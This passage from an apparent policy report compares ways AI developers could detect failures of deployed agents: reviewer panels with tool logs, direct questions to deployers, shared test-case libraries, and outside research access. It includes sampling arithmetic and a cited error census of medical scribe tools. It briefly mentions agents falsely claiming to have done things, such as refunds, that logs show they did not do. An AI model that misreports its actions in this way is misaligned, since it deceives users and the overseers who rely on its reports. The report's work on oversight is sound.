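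| Direct questions about quiet behaviors | About 15 minutes per deployer each quarter | Answers may reveal faults that a customer could sue over | People can't report what they never noticed |
| Shared library of test cases | About two days of an engineer's time per case, plus upkeep | System prompts reveal how a business works | Models will end up training on the cases |
| Access for outside researchers | Secure systems, staff and a privacy review for each project | Outsiders may see or infer customers' secrets | Developers fear bad publicity and leaks to rivals |

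The panel is the only one of the four that would directly measure how often deployers' agents fail. The cost is based on assumptions of six minutes per review and $60 per hour of staff time. Reviewers would stay inside their own companies and send the developer only counts and cleaned examples, which reduces the privacy problem. They would need the tool logs, because without them they would believe the agent's false claims, as the passenger did.

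*One note in three* (2026) illustrates what systematic checking can find. It is a census of errors in three AI tools that write medical notes, with 618 verified findings. In 53 of them, all from the same tool, the note omitted a likely diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient. A busy doctor could easily overlook such an omission because the rest of the note reads well.

A panel should include many deployers, even if each reviews only a few conversations. Conversations at one airline resemble one another, so they carry less information than the same number from different companies. The usual correction divides the sample size by

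1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of conversations per deployer and *ρ* measures how alike they are. If *ρ* is 0.02, then 250 conversations from each of 40 deployers are worth only about 1,700 independent ones. Fifty from each of 200 deployers are worth about 5,000, for the same reviewing time. But even 10,000 independent conversations would probably miss a behavior that occurs once in 100,000.

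Asking deployers direct questions takes much less effort. A question such as "Has the agent claimed to do something that your logs show it didn't do?" might prompt an engineer to check for the first time. The hospital system that Dai, Huang and colleagues studied also surveyed the users of its AI scribes, and 279 doctors answered, compared with the 55 who had commented in the app. Most of the 279 used other companies' tools, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the survey reached people who hadn't volunteered anything. Some praised the tools for accuracy, which a complaints channel would rarely record.

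A leading question can also produce false alarms. To estimate how often this happens, a developer could add a question about a fault its model can't have and count how many deployers say yes. It should also ask how each deployer checked, since "no, we compared 500 refunds with the bank records" is far better evidence than "not that we know of".

Sharing test cases would let others benefit from one airline's work. A deployer could use the machine-readable reports that Longpre and colleagues designed to send a cleaned case to several developers at once, and each could run it on its own models. To keep models from learning the answers, whoever runs the shared library could hold back some cases and regularly replace the published ones. Cases that would help attackers shouldn't be published.

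Of these groups, only outside researchers don't depend on a developer's or deployer's view of what counts as a problem. Giving them full access to customers' conversations is unrealistic, but they could use public datasets of conversations that users agreed to share. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that developers check these datasets against private traffic and publish how well they match. For agents, someone would first have to build such a dataset. Deployers could contribute sessions from test copies of their systems, with invented customers, though these would leave out some of the odd requests that real passengers make.

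If a developer could do only one of these, direct questions would be the easiest to start with. But without at least a small panel, the developer couldn't tell whether a deployer that answered "no" had an honest agent or had never checked.
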